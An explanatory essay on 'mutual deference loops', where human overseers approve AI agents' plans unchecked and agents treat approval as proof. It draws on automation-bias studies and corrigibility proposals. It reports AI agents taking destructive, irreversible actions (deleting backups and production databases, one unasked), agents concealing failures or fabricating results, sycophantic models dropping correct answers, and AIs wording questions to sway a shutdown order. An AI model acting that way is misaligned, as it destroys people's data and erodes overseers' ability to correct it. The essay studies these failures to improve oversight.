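# When human overseers trust the AI and the AI trusts their approval

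## How a plan can be approved without being checked

A mutual deference loop is a failure of oversight in which a person approves an AI's plan because the AI seems competent, the AI goes ahead because the person approved, and neither checks the plan against the facts. The term is a descriptive label, since the combination has no settled name. Researchers mostly study why people accept what machines tell them separately from why AI systems go along with what people tell them.

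The loop can arise wherever people supervise AI agents. An agent is a program that uses a language model to turn a goal stated in plain words into steps, then carries out those steps with software tools, such as by running commands, editing files or moving money. Some steps are hard to undo, so developers often make the agent get approval from an overseer first. The overseer (some authors write "principal") is the person with the authority to approve, correct or stop the agent. The European Union's AI Act treats human oversight of this general kind as a main protection against risk. But having an overseer does not guarantee oversight, as Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026).

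### A deleted backup

In a hypothetical case, a company's file server is nearly full, and an engineer asks an AI agent to free some space. The agent lists the folders by size and by when they were last opened. Near the top is "old_2024", a 400-gigabyte folder that nobody has opened for fourteen months. It holds the only backup of the company's customer records. The agent proposes to delete it and asks for approval in a message that correctly gives the folder's name, size and date, but not its contents.

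At this point the agent has figures about the disk but no information about what the company needs. It has not searched for a second copy. It infers that an unopened folder is unneeded, which works for most folders but fails for backups, because people open those only after something has gone wrong.

The engineer knows that the company keeps a backup, but a colleague set it up and she has never seen where it is. She does not know what old_2024 contains. She has time to find out, since this is the only request she has to answer all afternoon. But the agent can read the whole disk, and it has tidied the server a dozen times without trouble. She concludes that it must have checked what old_2024 contains, and approves the request.

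The agent's instructions require it to ask before any large deletion. It has asked and received approval. The agent assumes that someone who works for the company would have objected if the folder mattered, so it deletes the folder without checking further. No one notices the loss until months later, when the live database fails and the colleague goes to fetch the backup.

Either the agent or the engineer could have prevented all this by finding out that no other copy of the records existed. The agent could easily have searched the other drives, or the engineer could have asked her colleague. She assumed that the agent had examined the contents, while the agent proceeded as if she had compared the proposal with what she knew of the business. But she based her approval on the proposal, so it gave the agent no information beyond what the agent had supplied.

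An AI "relies" on an approval if it would have looked further or stopped had the overseer withheld approval or had asked a question instead. This is a claim about the AI's behaviour and assumes nothing about its internal workings.

In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, Alexey Grigorev describes letting Claude, Anthropic's AI model, clean up what he took to be newly created cloud resources. The agent used Terraform, a tool that builds and removes infrastructure according to a file recording what exists. It reasoned that Terraform should remove what Terraform had created, which seemed logical to him, and he did not stop the "destroy" command. He had not noticed that the agent had unpacked an archive and replaced the current file with an older one. The command took down his live course platform, including its database. It also deleted the snapshots he expected to restore from, according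 to Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, and recovery depended on a hidden copy that Amazon had kept. He later admitted that he had "over-relied on the AI agent", according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots*.

That is good evidence that the human trusted the AI. It is weaker evidence that the AI relied on his approval, because one of the causes Rootly lists is a mode that skips permission prompts, so it is hard to say how much his approval contributed to the AI running the command.

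### Permission and evidence

When an overseer with the authority to approve a plan says yes, the agent has permission to act, whether or not the overseer read the plan. The approval can also be evidence that the plan is sound, but only to the extent that the overseer would have been less likely to approve a bad one. If the overseer approves every plan, the approval provides no such evidence.

An approval gets its value as evidence from an independent check, in which someone examines the plan against the facts without relying on another party's verdict. A checker's catch rate is the share of faulty plans or actions they stop. The engineer's approval gave the agent valid permission for the deletion, but it added almost no evidence that the plan was sound, because it rested entirely on the agent's own proposal.

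The nearest existing concept comes from software development. In *The Responsibility Vacuum*, Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) distinguish the authority to approve a decision from the capacity to understand it, meaning the time, attention and access needed to work out what the decision does and how it could fail. A responsibility vacuum exists when a decision has taken effect and nobody had both the authority and the capacity. They also point out that the records conceal the problem, because the log entry is the same whether a reviewer read the code or only glanced at the passing result of the automated tests.

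Romanchuk and Bondar attribute this to a mismatch of rates. If agents generate G decisions per hour and a reviewer can properly verify H, review works while G stays at or below H. Once G exceeds H by a wide enough margin, reviewers fall back on signals that are quick to check, and adding more automated tests only gives them more of these signals. Romanchuk and Bondar argue from stated assumptions and do not measure where the threshold lies, which they say the argument does not require.

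Their explanation doesn't cover the backup case. The engineer had only one request to review and a free afternoon, but she didn't check it because the agent appeared to have done so already. Overload surely makes a mutual deference loop more likely, and so does approval fatigue, the decline in attention from answering many approval requests. But the loop can also occur when reviewers have plenty of time, and an organisation that only counts requests per reviewer would miss those cases.

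Software, like people, can accept a report of a check in place of the check itself. Romanchuk and Bondar give a schematic example of a program that accepts an agent's work if the output contains the words "tests: pass". The program accepts the work whether those words summarise a real test run or the agent merely wrote them. An agent makes the same mistake when it treats a human's approval as proof that a plan is sound.

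An approval can also be good evidence about a plan but not about the details of carrying it out. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that a user who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in the exact values the agent later passes to a command. If the engineer had approved "remove old folders", she would have given the agent permission to delete old_2024 without judging whether that folder should be deleted.

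The confusion can also affect later decisions. Developers often use people's reactions to train and evaluate AI systems. If they count approvals as successes, Mitchell and colleagues argue, a system may learn to produce confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim, because tired overseers approve those quickly. They present this feedback loop as a possibility and do not demonstrate it. Approvals could also affect how closely people supervise an agent in future. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that people cannot approve every action in a long chain, and recommends relaxing approval requirements for agents that have demonstrated reliability. This is sensible if reliability is judged by outcomes, but if it is judged by past approvals, an agent could be given more freedom because its overseers approved plans without checking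 them.

### Where the mistake begins

In the backup case, the agent made an error and the engineer let it through. Her mistake is an example of automation bias, which Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) define in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* as the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system. They distinguish two errors that follow from it. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. In a commission error, a person acts on the system's wrong advice. The engineer made both errors when she followed the agent's bad advice to delete the folder and assumed there was no backup to worry about because the agent had not warned her of one. Both errors predate present AI, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report*, trace them to research on aviation and monitoring tasks.

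In another version of this example, the human makes the mistake. The engineer wrongly believes that her colleague keeps a second copy on another server, and she tells the agent, "Delete old_2024, we have another copy." The agent could find out that there is no other copy by looking, but the instruction is clear and comes from the right person, so it deletes the folder.

Her sentence contains an order and a factual claim. Her position lets her decide what happens to the folder, but it has no bearing on what is on the other server. An agent could accept the order as permission and still test the claim. The loop closes when the agent treats her authority to give the order as evidence that the claim is true.

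Research on the AI's side of the problem is mostly about sycophancy, an AI's tendency to go along with what a user believes or prefers against the evidence. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that when a person asked a model to reconsider an answer, the model treated the request itself as a sign that the answer was wrong. An overseer who challenges a correct decision may therefore talk the AI out of it, then take the AI's change of answer as confirmation that the decision was wrong. The paper attributes this behaviour to training on human ratings, which rewards agreement. That explanation fits the behaviour, but the researchers could not examine the models' internals to test it.

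Such agreement can mislead because it may only reflect what the person already believes. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) models this with probability. Suppose a person holds a hypothesis h\* about how some part of the world works. An honest source supplies data d drawn from the process that is really at work, p(d | true process). A sycophantic source supplies data that the person's hypothesis would predict, p(d | h\*). Someone who mistakes sycophantic data for honest data will grow more confident in h\* even if it is false, despite reasoning correctly from what they have seen. In the paper's experiment, people had to discover a rule behind number sequences. Sycophantic examples made them less likely to find it and more confident in their guesses, which the paper calls a "false sense of verification". When an agent carries out the engineer's instruction without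 objecting, she can likewise mistake its compliance for confirmation of her belief about the second copy.

An AI can also defer to another machine. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) uses the vocabulary of automation bias to ask whether language models that audit code rely too much on a scanning program's assurances. A model could therefore make the same errors as a human overseer, and in a system of several agents, the "overseer" whose approval an agent relies on may itself be a model.

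The overseer has the last chance to catch a mistake in the AI's plan, while the AI has the last chance to catch one in its instructions. Training the AI to follow instructions more exactly would make matters worse when the instructions are wrong.

### What the loop is not

Deception needs a different remedy. Mitchell and colleagues discuss agents that conceal their failures from the people above them, such as by fabricating files or presenting results they cannot support. In the backup case, every statement the agent made was true, so even a perfect lie detector would have found nothing. A complete log of the agent's actions would have helped only if the engineer had read it and noticed that the agent never searched for a second copy.

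An overseer can also check a plan carefully and still miss a flaw because she lacks the knowledge to judge it. This differs from the loop because she needs training or a second expert, whereas the engineer needed only to ask one question. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), which draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, lists adequate knowledge of the system as a requirement for effective oversight, along with sufficient observation of its actions, meaningful control, and intervention in time. Overseers must often lack the knowledge they need, because people hand work to an AI partly for expertise they don't have. Modern War Institute's *The System and the Singularity* says an agent's human partner is rarely expert enough to audit its output.

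In practice, the two will often be hard to tell apart. People who know they cannot judge a plan have more reason to assume that the AI has judged it for them, and their approval looks the same to an observer as the engineer's.

Some accidents with agents involve no approval at all. *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* (Jacobs, 2026) describes how, in April 2026, an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the production database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses. The same call to the cloud provider erased the recent backups. The agent was trying to fix a credential mismatch, and nobody had asked for the deletion. It later wrote that it had guessed instead of verifying, though such explanations are weak evidence of what drove a model's behaviour. As in a mutual deference loop, nobody checked the action first. But the agent had no human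 approval to rely on, and narrower access rights or a confirmation step would have been the obvious protection. In a mutual deference loop, the confirmation step already exists and has been completed, but without anyone checking the plan.

### Why corrigible AI depends on the overseer's check

The loop matters most for proposals to make the first very powerful AI systems corrigible. An AI is corrigible if it helps its overseers understand, correct and stop it. Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, propose making this the AI's one overriding aim instead of trying to specify human values in advance. *Corrigibility should be an AI's only goal* (2024) presents the approach as a way to buy time during a period of acute risk, so that people could evaluate longer-term strategies with the help of smarter-than-human minds.

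Potham and Harms describe such an AI as one that checks for irreversible damage before it acts, asks for guidance when an instruction is ambiguous, and warns its principal of dangers it can see. It then leaves the decision, and the responsibility, with the principal. An AI that overrode people whenever it judged them mistaken would remove the control that the proposal is meant to protect, and its own judgement might be what needs correcting.

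The drawback is that only the overseer can stop errors that this kind of AI fails to notice. A warning may not help with the errors it half notices, either. "This deletion cannot be undone" would have been true of old_2024, but the engineer could not have learned from it whether anyone had looked for a second copy. People may well check plans less if they have heard that the AI is careful and always defers to them.

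Potham and Harms acknowledge that their proposal places demands on people. They call for certification programmes to ensure that principals have technical competence, ethical grounding and decision-making ability. Such a certificate would show that a person can judge a plan, which the engineer could already do.

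## Why human overseers approve without checking

Ignorance and overload don't explain why the engineer in the backup case approved the deletion. Psychologists have studied this kind of lapse since the early 1990s, at first in aircraft cockpits, where computers were taking over much of the monitoring of engines and navigation. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) cites an early simulator study by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues in which an automated checklist advised pilots to shut down an engine that was not on fire. Three-quarters of the pilots complied, although their instruments contradicted the checklist. Only a quarter of the pilots using a traditional checklist made the same mistake.

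### How trust takes the place of checking

People who work with a machine that is nearly always right come to expect its next output to be right too. Some of this trust exists before they have used the machine. Jovchevski and colleagues describe an experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues in which most participants predicted that an automated aid would outperform a human assistant by a wide margin. When the researchers explained why the aid might make mistakes, participants trusted it more, even though they had learned that it made twice as many errors as they did.

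Once overseers trust the machine, they check it less. Checking takes effort, and each check that finds nothing makes the next one seem less worthwhile, so their attention moves to other tasks. The machine is usually right, so usually nothing alerts them that they have stopped checking. A visible failure brings their attention back, and it seems to affect them more than a run of correct outputs does. But such a failure may not come for a long time if the machine is good, or if its mistakes, like a deleted backup, only come to light months later.

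Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey used this pattern in a 2010 review to connect complacency with automation bias. Complacency occurs when people monitoring an automated process detect fewer malfunctions than they would if they ran it by hand. Automation bias affects decisions that people make with a machine's advice. Parasuraman and Manzey explain both as responses, conscious or unconscious, to "overtrust in the proper function of an automated system". People who trust a system too much look at the underlying information less often, or look at it without taking it in. The bias tends to be stronger when a machine recommends a specific action instead of only helping with the analysis, and when it doesn't indicate how confident it is in each case. The agent's request to delete old_2024 met both conditions.

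People show this bias even when they have only one task, although early researchers thought it depended on having several at once. Jovchevski and colleagues cite an experiment in which 120 final-year medical students prescribed drugs in a simulated electronic system. In simple scenarios, wrong advice from the software raised commission errors by 65.8 per cent and omission errors by 33.3 per cent, compared with working without advice. This was partly because the students looked up less of the information that could have exposed the bad advice. The engineer had nothing else to attend to, so her situation was closer to the students' than to that of a pilot in a busy cockpit.

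An AI's failure to flag a problem can mislead people as much as its advice. When an aid reliably flags problems, people learn to treat the lack of a warning as an all-clear, which works only for problems the aid can detect. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI failed to mark, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) was 71 per cent when they worked alone and 39 per cent when they had the AI. The sample was small, and the researchers had deliberately filled the test set with AI errors. Still, the readers were specialists, and the lack of a prompt seems to have made them less likely to see cancers they could otherwise have found.

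People may also check less because they feel that the machine shares responsibility for the outcome. Sometimes they share responsibility deliberately, to protect themselves. Jovchevski and colleagues mention a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom did not find software for predicting reoffending especially reliable but preferred to use it because it lowered the professional risk of their decisions. Jovchevski and colleagues don't count this as automation bias, since the judges and lawyers did not trust the software, but an overseer who approves a plan for professional cover has not checked it either.

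### The first simulator experiments

In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the experiment that most later work builds on. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes the design. Eighty students each flew eight short flights on a desktop simulator. They had to keep a moving target centred with a joystick, press a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map, and press other buttons when any of four gauges entered a red zone. Half also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do.

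Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions on six more. The researchers had told the students that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and map were always accurate, so the students could catch any error by glancing at the relevant gauge or the map.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six. The aided group therefore caught about 59 per cent of these events and the unaided group 97 per cent. (The discussion in Skitka's report gives 65 per cent for the aided group, which does not match the reported average.) The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them. Nearly a quarter followed all six, and only one student followed none.

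Aviation Today's *Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) took these results as a reason for alarm about modern cockpits and their "seductively comforting displays". The results on the twelve faulty events justify that alarm. But students with the aid gave more correct responses overall (88.67 out of 100, against 83.68 for those without it), so removing it would have eliminated the bias but made performance worse.

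Trust in the aid may not fully explain why the students missed events when it was silent. They guessed that it announced about 81 per cent of events, when the true figure was 94 per cent, so they did not think it was infallible. Skitka also found no sign that they put their attention to better use elsewhere. Students with the aid tracked the target no better than those without it, and they found the work just as hard.

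Off-loading responsibility fits the data better as an explanation. Students who agreed more strongly in a later questionnaire that the aid let them off-load responsibility had made more errors, with a correlation of 0.44 for omissions and 0.66 for commissions. These correlations are sizeable, but they come from only 39 people, and students who had leaned on the aid may have reported an attitude that matched their behaviour. The students were also earning course credit on an unfamiliar task where nothing was at stake. The engine-fire study provides some evidence that the basic effect does not depend on those conditions.

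### A second person, and someone to answer to

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick also tested whether having a second person watching would help. In an experiment published in 2000, they had 48 students fly alone and 96 fly in pairs, with the same kind of aid and again six unannounced events and six wrong instructions. Pairs and solo performers were equally likely to miss the unannounced events and to follow the wrong instructions.

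Over the whole experiment, participants missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events, or about 31 per cent. If two people each miss 31 per cent of events, and their lapses are independent, both will miss the same event only about 10 per cent of the time (0.31 × 0.31). The pairs' miss rate was nowhere near that low. Two people who wait for the same aid to alert them tend to miss the same things, and each may also put in less effort because the other is there, which psychologists call social loafing.

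The design did make it hard for the second person to help. The "co-pilot" had to work through multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties, and only the "pilot" could press the buttons. A second person who only had to look for errors might have done better. But many organisations would add a second approver in much the same way, by giving another busy person the same summary from the same agent.

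Skitka also varied the instructions. Telling participants that they must verify the aid's messages had no significant effect, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to every message. Explaining the two kinds of error reduced commission errors to 2.59 out of six, compared with 3.84 under ordinary instructions, but left omission errors unchanged. This is probably because a wrong instruction gives people something to check, while nothing on the screen prompts them to look for an event the aid has missed.

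Holding people accountable for their decisions has had mixed results. *Automation Bias*, a 1998 study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, found that imposing accountability on pilots in airline-style "glass cockpits", where screens replace dials, had no significant effect on their performance. When the researchers reanalyzed the data, they found that pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. Feeling accountable may have led them to check, or careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable. In a 2000 study by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, students showed less automation bias when the researchers held them accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions.

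Whether people are held accountable probably matters less than what they are held accountable for. The engineer would have been held accountable for a full disk that afternoon and, as far as she could see, for nothing else.

Mosier and colleagues also found that pilots describing how they had reached a decision tended to "remember" confirming signs that they would have expected to see but that had not been there. If overseers do the same, they will report checking plans more often than they did, even when they answer honestly.

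### Doctors given wrong advice

Much of the recent evidence comes from medicine, because researchers can give doctors a case with a known answer and attach bad advice to it. The largest effects come from Dratsch and colleagues (2023), whose study Sánchez reviews. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a rating that the radiologists believed an AI had produced. This rating was right on the first 10 images, so that the radiologists would learn to trust it, and wrong on 12 of the other 40.

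| Radiologists' experience | Correct rating when the suggestion was right | Correct rating when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but the very experienced readers still got more than half of the mammograms with incorrect suggestions wrong. The researchers wrote the suggestions themselves instead of using an AI, and a tool that was wrong on 12 of 40 cases would be far worse than those in clinical use. The readings also had no consequences for any patient. The higher percentages come from images with correct suggestions, so the gap combines the help from good advice with the harm from bad advice, and does not show how the same radiologists would have done alone.

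*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) summarises another experiment, which does compare AI advice with no advice. Among 223 healthcare professionals, correct AI advice greatly improved decisions, while incorrect advice reduced accuracy significantly below the no-advice baseline.

People trained in the use of AI can still be misled by it. In a randomised trial that Sánchez describes, all 44 physicians had recently completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. The researchers gave half of them ordinary suggestions from a language model and the other half suggestions with serious errors planted in three of six written cases. Physicians were free to consult the model or ignore it, but those who received the planted errors reasoned less accurately. Since every participant had taken the course, we can't tell from the trial whether the training reduced the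 effect.

A pathology experiment gives a much lower figure. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 specialists to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue, then to repeat the task two weeks later with predictions from a working AI model. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25 per cent, the minimum for a common kind of DNA test. In 67 of the 560 aided estimates, a specialist switched to the AI's side of that line. Of these switches, 29 corrected an error and 38 replaced a correct estimate with a wrong one. Rosbach and colleagues divide 38 by 560 to get an automation bias rate of about 7 per cent.

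That 7 per cent isn't comparable with the mammography results, because its denominator includes all the cases where the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. The share of wrong predictions that specialists accepted against their own correct judgement must be higher. But some of the 38 may have had nothing to do with the AI. Experts vary a good deal on this task, and without a second unaided round we can't know how many would have gone from right to wrong anyway.

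A finer measure comes from how far the specialists moved towards the AI's number. Researchers on advice-taking often use the "weight of advice":

weight of advice = (F − I) / (A − I)

Here I is a person's initial estimate, A is the advice and F is the final estimate. Someone who first says 20 per cent, sees the AI say 40, and settles on 30 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues used a version of this measure that always falls between 0 and 1, and found an average weight of 0.51. Splitting the difference is sensible when the advice is independent and about as good as one's own estimate, but the specialists also moved towards poor predictions, though by less.

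The specialists abandoned correct judgements equally often with and without a ten-second countdown, 19 times in 280 in each case. But when they did, their final estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. With so few cases, this pattern may not hold elsewhere, but if it does, giving overseers more time would make their mistakes smaller without making them rarer.

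The AI still made the specialists more accurate on average. It also made them more confident, and they relied on it most when they felt most confident in the answers they gave with its help.

### Weak and strong automation bias

These experiments mix people who never looked at the contrary evidence with people who looked at it and set it aside. Jovchevski and colleagues separate the two. In weak automation bias, a person follows the machine's advice, or its silence, without checking contrary evidence within easy reach. In strong automation bias, the person has seen the contrary evidence and follows the machine anyway. In both cases, the evidence must be accessible in practice to someone in that role. A reviewer isn't biased under this definition if finding the evidence would have taken more time than her employer gave her.

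The engineer's lapse was weak automation bias, because she didn't look inside the folder or ask her colleague. It would have been strong automation bias if she had opened the folder, seen a file called "customer_records_backup", and still approved the deletion because she assumed the agent had a good reason. Jovchevski and colleagues consider the distinction morally important. They regard the weak form as a kind of negligence. The strong form is deference, in which people treat the machine's judgement as more authoritative than their own because it comes from the machine, and so stop exercising the judgement they were employed to provide.

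It is harder to show that the strong form is common. Jovchevski and colleagues offer the pathology experiment as a close match, since specialists gave up correct judgements of their own. But the specialists made their first estimates alone and their second with the AI two weeks later, a gap meant to keep them from remembering their first answers. A specialist who had forgotten her first estimate could not have been overriding it.

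Klingbeil and colleagues (2024) had participants study a stranger's record in a cooperation game and judge whether the stranger would cooperate. Among those who thought it very likely that the stranger would not, 6 per cent chose to cooperate when they received no advice. When advice labelled as coming from an AI recommended cooperation, 44 per cent cooperated, against the judgment they had just formed. The same advice from a human expert had no significant effect.

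Jovchevski and colleagues argue that trust in an AI system is well placed when it matches what the system can actually do, however confident the person feels. They are replying to the objection that overseers may be right to defer to a system when they doubt their own judgement and have seen it do well. They imagine a loan officer who thinks, without much confidence, that an applicant with irregular income is creditworthy. An AI scoring system labels the applicant high-risk. The officer knows that the system's data contain too few people with such incomes, but defers to it because it has usually been accurate.

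The example works because the officer has a reason to doubt the machine in this case but lets its general record outweigh that reason. When an overseer has no such reason, the objection is stronger than Jovchevski and colleagues allow. A person's low confidence in their own judgment may be accurate, and then it is sensible to follow the better judge.

### Evidence of too little trust

People also reject good advice from machines. Dietvorst and colleagues (2015) documented algorithm aversion, in which people who have seen an algorithm make a mistake often avoid or override it, even when it still outperforms human judgement. A trial of 50 physicians that Sánchez reviews gives an idea of how much rejecting good advice can lower performance. Physicians who worked through difficult written cases with GPT-4, an OpenAI language model released in 2023, had a median score of 76 per cent, against 74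 per cent for those with conventional resources. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. The physicians can't have been copying its answers, but nobody measured why they gained so little from it.

Aversion mostly follows errors that people have seen, while automation bias grows when errors are rare or hidden, so the two conflict less than they seem to. When a capable agent's worst mistakes surface months later, its overseers stay prone to automation bias, and for longer as the agent improves.

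People may not defer to algorithms more than to human experts. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments on public-sector decisions in the Netherlands, and participants in all three were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than the same prediction from a human expert. In one experiment, participants were more inclined to follow advice that agreed with stereotypes about a social group, whether it came from a person or an algorithm, which the paper calls "selective adherence". Civil servants in the last experiment did not show this pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that a recent national scandal over a discriminatory algorithm had made them more cautious.

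Sánchez describes a similar result in medicine, where wrong advice harmed physicians' accuracy about equally whether they believed it came from an AI or from a human expert. Klingbeil and colleagues found the opposite, so whether an AI label adds anything remains open. A mutual deference loop can form either way, since it only requires the overseer to accept a plan because its source seems competent, which people do with colleagues too.

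Selective adherence suggests that overseers are most likely to miss a dangerous plan when it seems plausible. If people question advice that surprises them and accept advice that fits what they already think, they are likely to approve a proposal to delete a folder called "old_2024" without checking what is in it.

### When relying on the machine is reasonable

Overseers need not check everything. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, which Sánchez also covers, breast screening with AI support detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading by two radiologists. It also cut the reading workload by 44 per cent. Jovchevski and colleagues accept that deferring to a machine can be rational when it reliably does much better than people at something they cannot verify, or could verify only by spending an unreasonable amount of time. In such cases, human intervention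 may do harm.

Whether a human check improves on the machine depends on two rates. Let e be the share of cases the machine gets wrong, c the reviewer's catch rate on those, and f the share of the machine's correct outputs that the reviewer spoils. If the reviewer puts right every error she catches, her net contribution per case is:

e × c − (1 − e) × f

Human monitoring can add very little to an automated aid. In Skitka's study, the aid mishandled 12 events in 100. On average, students handled about 5.6 of those correctly, but they made errors on about five of the 88 events that the aid got right. Their monitoring gained them less than one event in 100 over simply obeying the aid.

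An agent's errors rarely do equal harm, but counting them this way treats them as if they did. Suppose an agent is wrong about one deletion in 200, and its overseer would catch half of those mistakes. Leaving aside good deletions that she stops by accident, she prevents one loss for every 400 checks. That wastes her time if the folders hold temporary files, but 400 short conversations with a colleague are worthwhile if one folder holds the only copy of the customer records.

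The effort of checking also matters. Sánchez suggests that AI helps most in tasks such as screening because a doctor can check a marked spot by looking at it, whereas checking a proposed diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as reaching one. He presents this as an untested hypothesis, but it fits the difference between the screening trial and the GPT-4 trial. An agent's plan can also be easy or hard to check. An overseer can confirm a folder's size in a second but might need a day to confirm that no program depends on the folder.

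Relying on AI can also weaken an overseer's ability to check it. Sánchez reports on 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland who began to use AI to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of examinations in the three months before, and in 22.4 per cent of the examinations they did without AI in the three months after. The comparison was not randomised, and a change in the mix of patients could account for some of the drop. If the effect is real, overseers who rely on AI, even sensibly, may become worse at judging its work over time.

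The agent had tidied the server a dozen times, which gave the engineer good evidence that it could find large, unused folders but hardly any that it could tell which folder the company would need after a disaster. She knew that a backup existed and whom to ask about it, information the agent didn't have. She could reasonably rely on the agent for folder sizes and dates, but relying on it for the rest meant not using this knowledge, which was all she could add to the agent's work.

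## What a corrigible AI is meant to do with a doubtful plan

The agent in the backup case followed its instructions by getting approval before it acted. Some researchers who want AI to be corrigible would expect more of it. Max Harms gives the most detailed account. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation concerned with the dangers of AI far more capable than people. In 2024 he proposed making corrigibility an AI's only goal, an idea he later developed with Ram Potham. Harms doesn't think one sentence can define corrigibility, so he explains it through dozens of short stories about a corrigible agent called Cora and her overseer, Prince.

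Cora does housework and runs errands. Harms writes her as a character with thoughts, but suggests that readers imagine an AI without an ego, closer to a tool. Her only aim is to keep Prince able to correct her flaws and mistakes. She doesn't otherwise care whether he is happy or whether other people come to harm. She warns him of dangers because he can't correct a mistake he doesn't know about.

### Doubts before and after an order

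In "Sub-Agent Stability", Prince wants a computer chip factory and proposes that Cora speed up the work by copying herself. She resists at first because any flaw in her could pass to every copy. When Prince insists, she triple-checks that he understands the risks, then obeys, testing each copy for flaws as she makes it.

In "Principal-Looping", the factory is running and Cora realises that a toxic by-product is building up. She suspects that Prince will tell her to ignore it, and that ignoring it could cause deaths or damage the environment. She tells him about the by-product, sets out the options and the result she expects from each, and leaves the decision to him. She does this even though she could save time by carrying on as if he had already answered, or could clean up the waste without telling him.

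The agent in the backup case acted on its guess that the engineer would have objected if the folder mattered. Cora also has a guess about Prince, but she still gives him the facts. In the backup case, she would presumably have told the engineer that she had not looked inside old_2024 or searched for a second copy.

On the podcast Doom Debates, Harms compared a corrigible AI to a good personal assistant who comes back from an errand with a decision the boss ought to make, or with information the boss may not have. The host suggested that an off switch was the minimum definition of corrigibility. Harms disagreed, saying that an AI can be easy to shut down and still manipulate its overseer.

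Older definitions focus more on shutdown. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) restates an influential 2015 list by Nate Soares and colleagues. Among other things, the agent must shut down when asked, and must not stop people from pressing the shutdown button or try to get it pressed. The wiki entry *Corrigibility* (2025) likewise defines a corrigible agent as one that doesn't interfere with attempts to correct it. It treats active help, such as rebuilding a broken shutdown button, as a stronger form of corrigibility that people might not want. The agent that deleted the backup could have met these narrower requirements, since it would have stopped if the engineer had told it to.

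### Where the loop can still form

Cora finds out whether Prince understands the risks of a plan, which doesn't establish that the plan is good. Harms intends this, because he thinks a corrigible agent's job is to ensure that any irrecoverable disaster it causes is "downstream of an informed principal", not to avoid disaster.

He gives a numerical example. An action is worth 100 to the overseer if it succeeds, but there is a 40 per cent chance of an irreversible mistake that would leave him with −100. Its expected value is:

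0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × (−100) = 20

If doing nothing is worth zero, an AI that simply served the overseer's preferences might reasonably take the gamble. A corrigible AI would take it only if the overseer had already ordered the action and confirmed that he understood the risks. His order doesn't change the 40 per cent chance of failure, but it means he has chosen to run that risk.

But Prince can only confirm that he understands the risks as Cora has described them. If she has mistakenly put the chance of failure at 4 per cent, he can repeat her warning perfectly and neither will know the real risk. Likewise, the engineer could have confirmed that she knew the deletion was permanent without learning that no other copy existed.

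The wording of the question also matters. Harms raises this when he explains why he wants more than an obedient AI. Suppose an overseer orders a shutdown, and the AI can choose how to ask whether he means it. Several ways of asking would look reasonable to him, but some would lead him to withdraw the order. An AI that only follows orders has no particular reason to avoid the wording that gets the answer it favours. Harms expects a corrigible AI to avoid manipulating people, though he also considers manipulation the hard part of defining corrigibility. An AI can also bias the answer unintentionally. "May I delete a folder that nobody has opened for fourteen months?" encourages the overseer to say yes, while "I don't know what is in this folder. May I delete it?" encourages him to ask a question first.

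Cora also decides what not to mention. In "Relevance", she sees a bird through the window and considers telling Prince her thoughts about it, in case they are flawed. She decides not to, because the thoughts seem logical and unlikely to be flawed, and telling him might distract him from something more important. This is sensible for thoughts about a bird, but it means that Prince mostly hears about the errors Cora already suspects, and the dangerous ones may be those she is confident about. She could also have judged "Nobody opens this folder, so nobody needs it" to be logical and not mentioned it.

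To guard against this, Cora writes down even her irrelevant thoughts in a journal that Prince can search. In another story, he reads in it that she has found a cheap way to treat stomach ulcers with rice flour. She never told him because she had been looking for ways to make money and saw no profit in it. He tells her to report such discoveries in future, but he could correct her only because he happened to read the journal. Harms lists the episode among the drawbacks of a purely corrigible agent.

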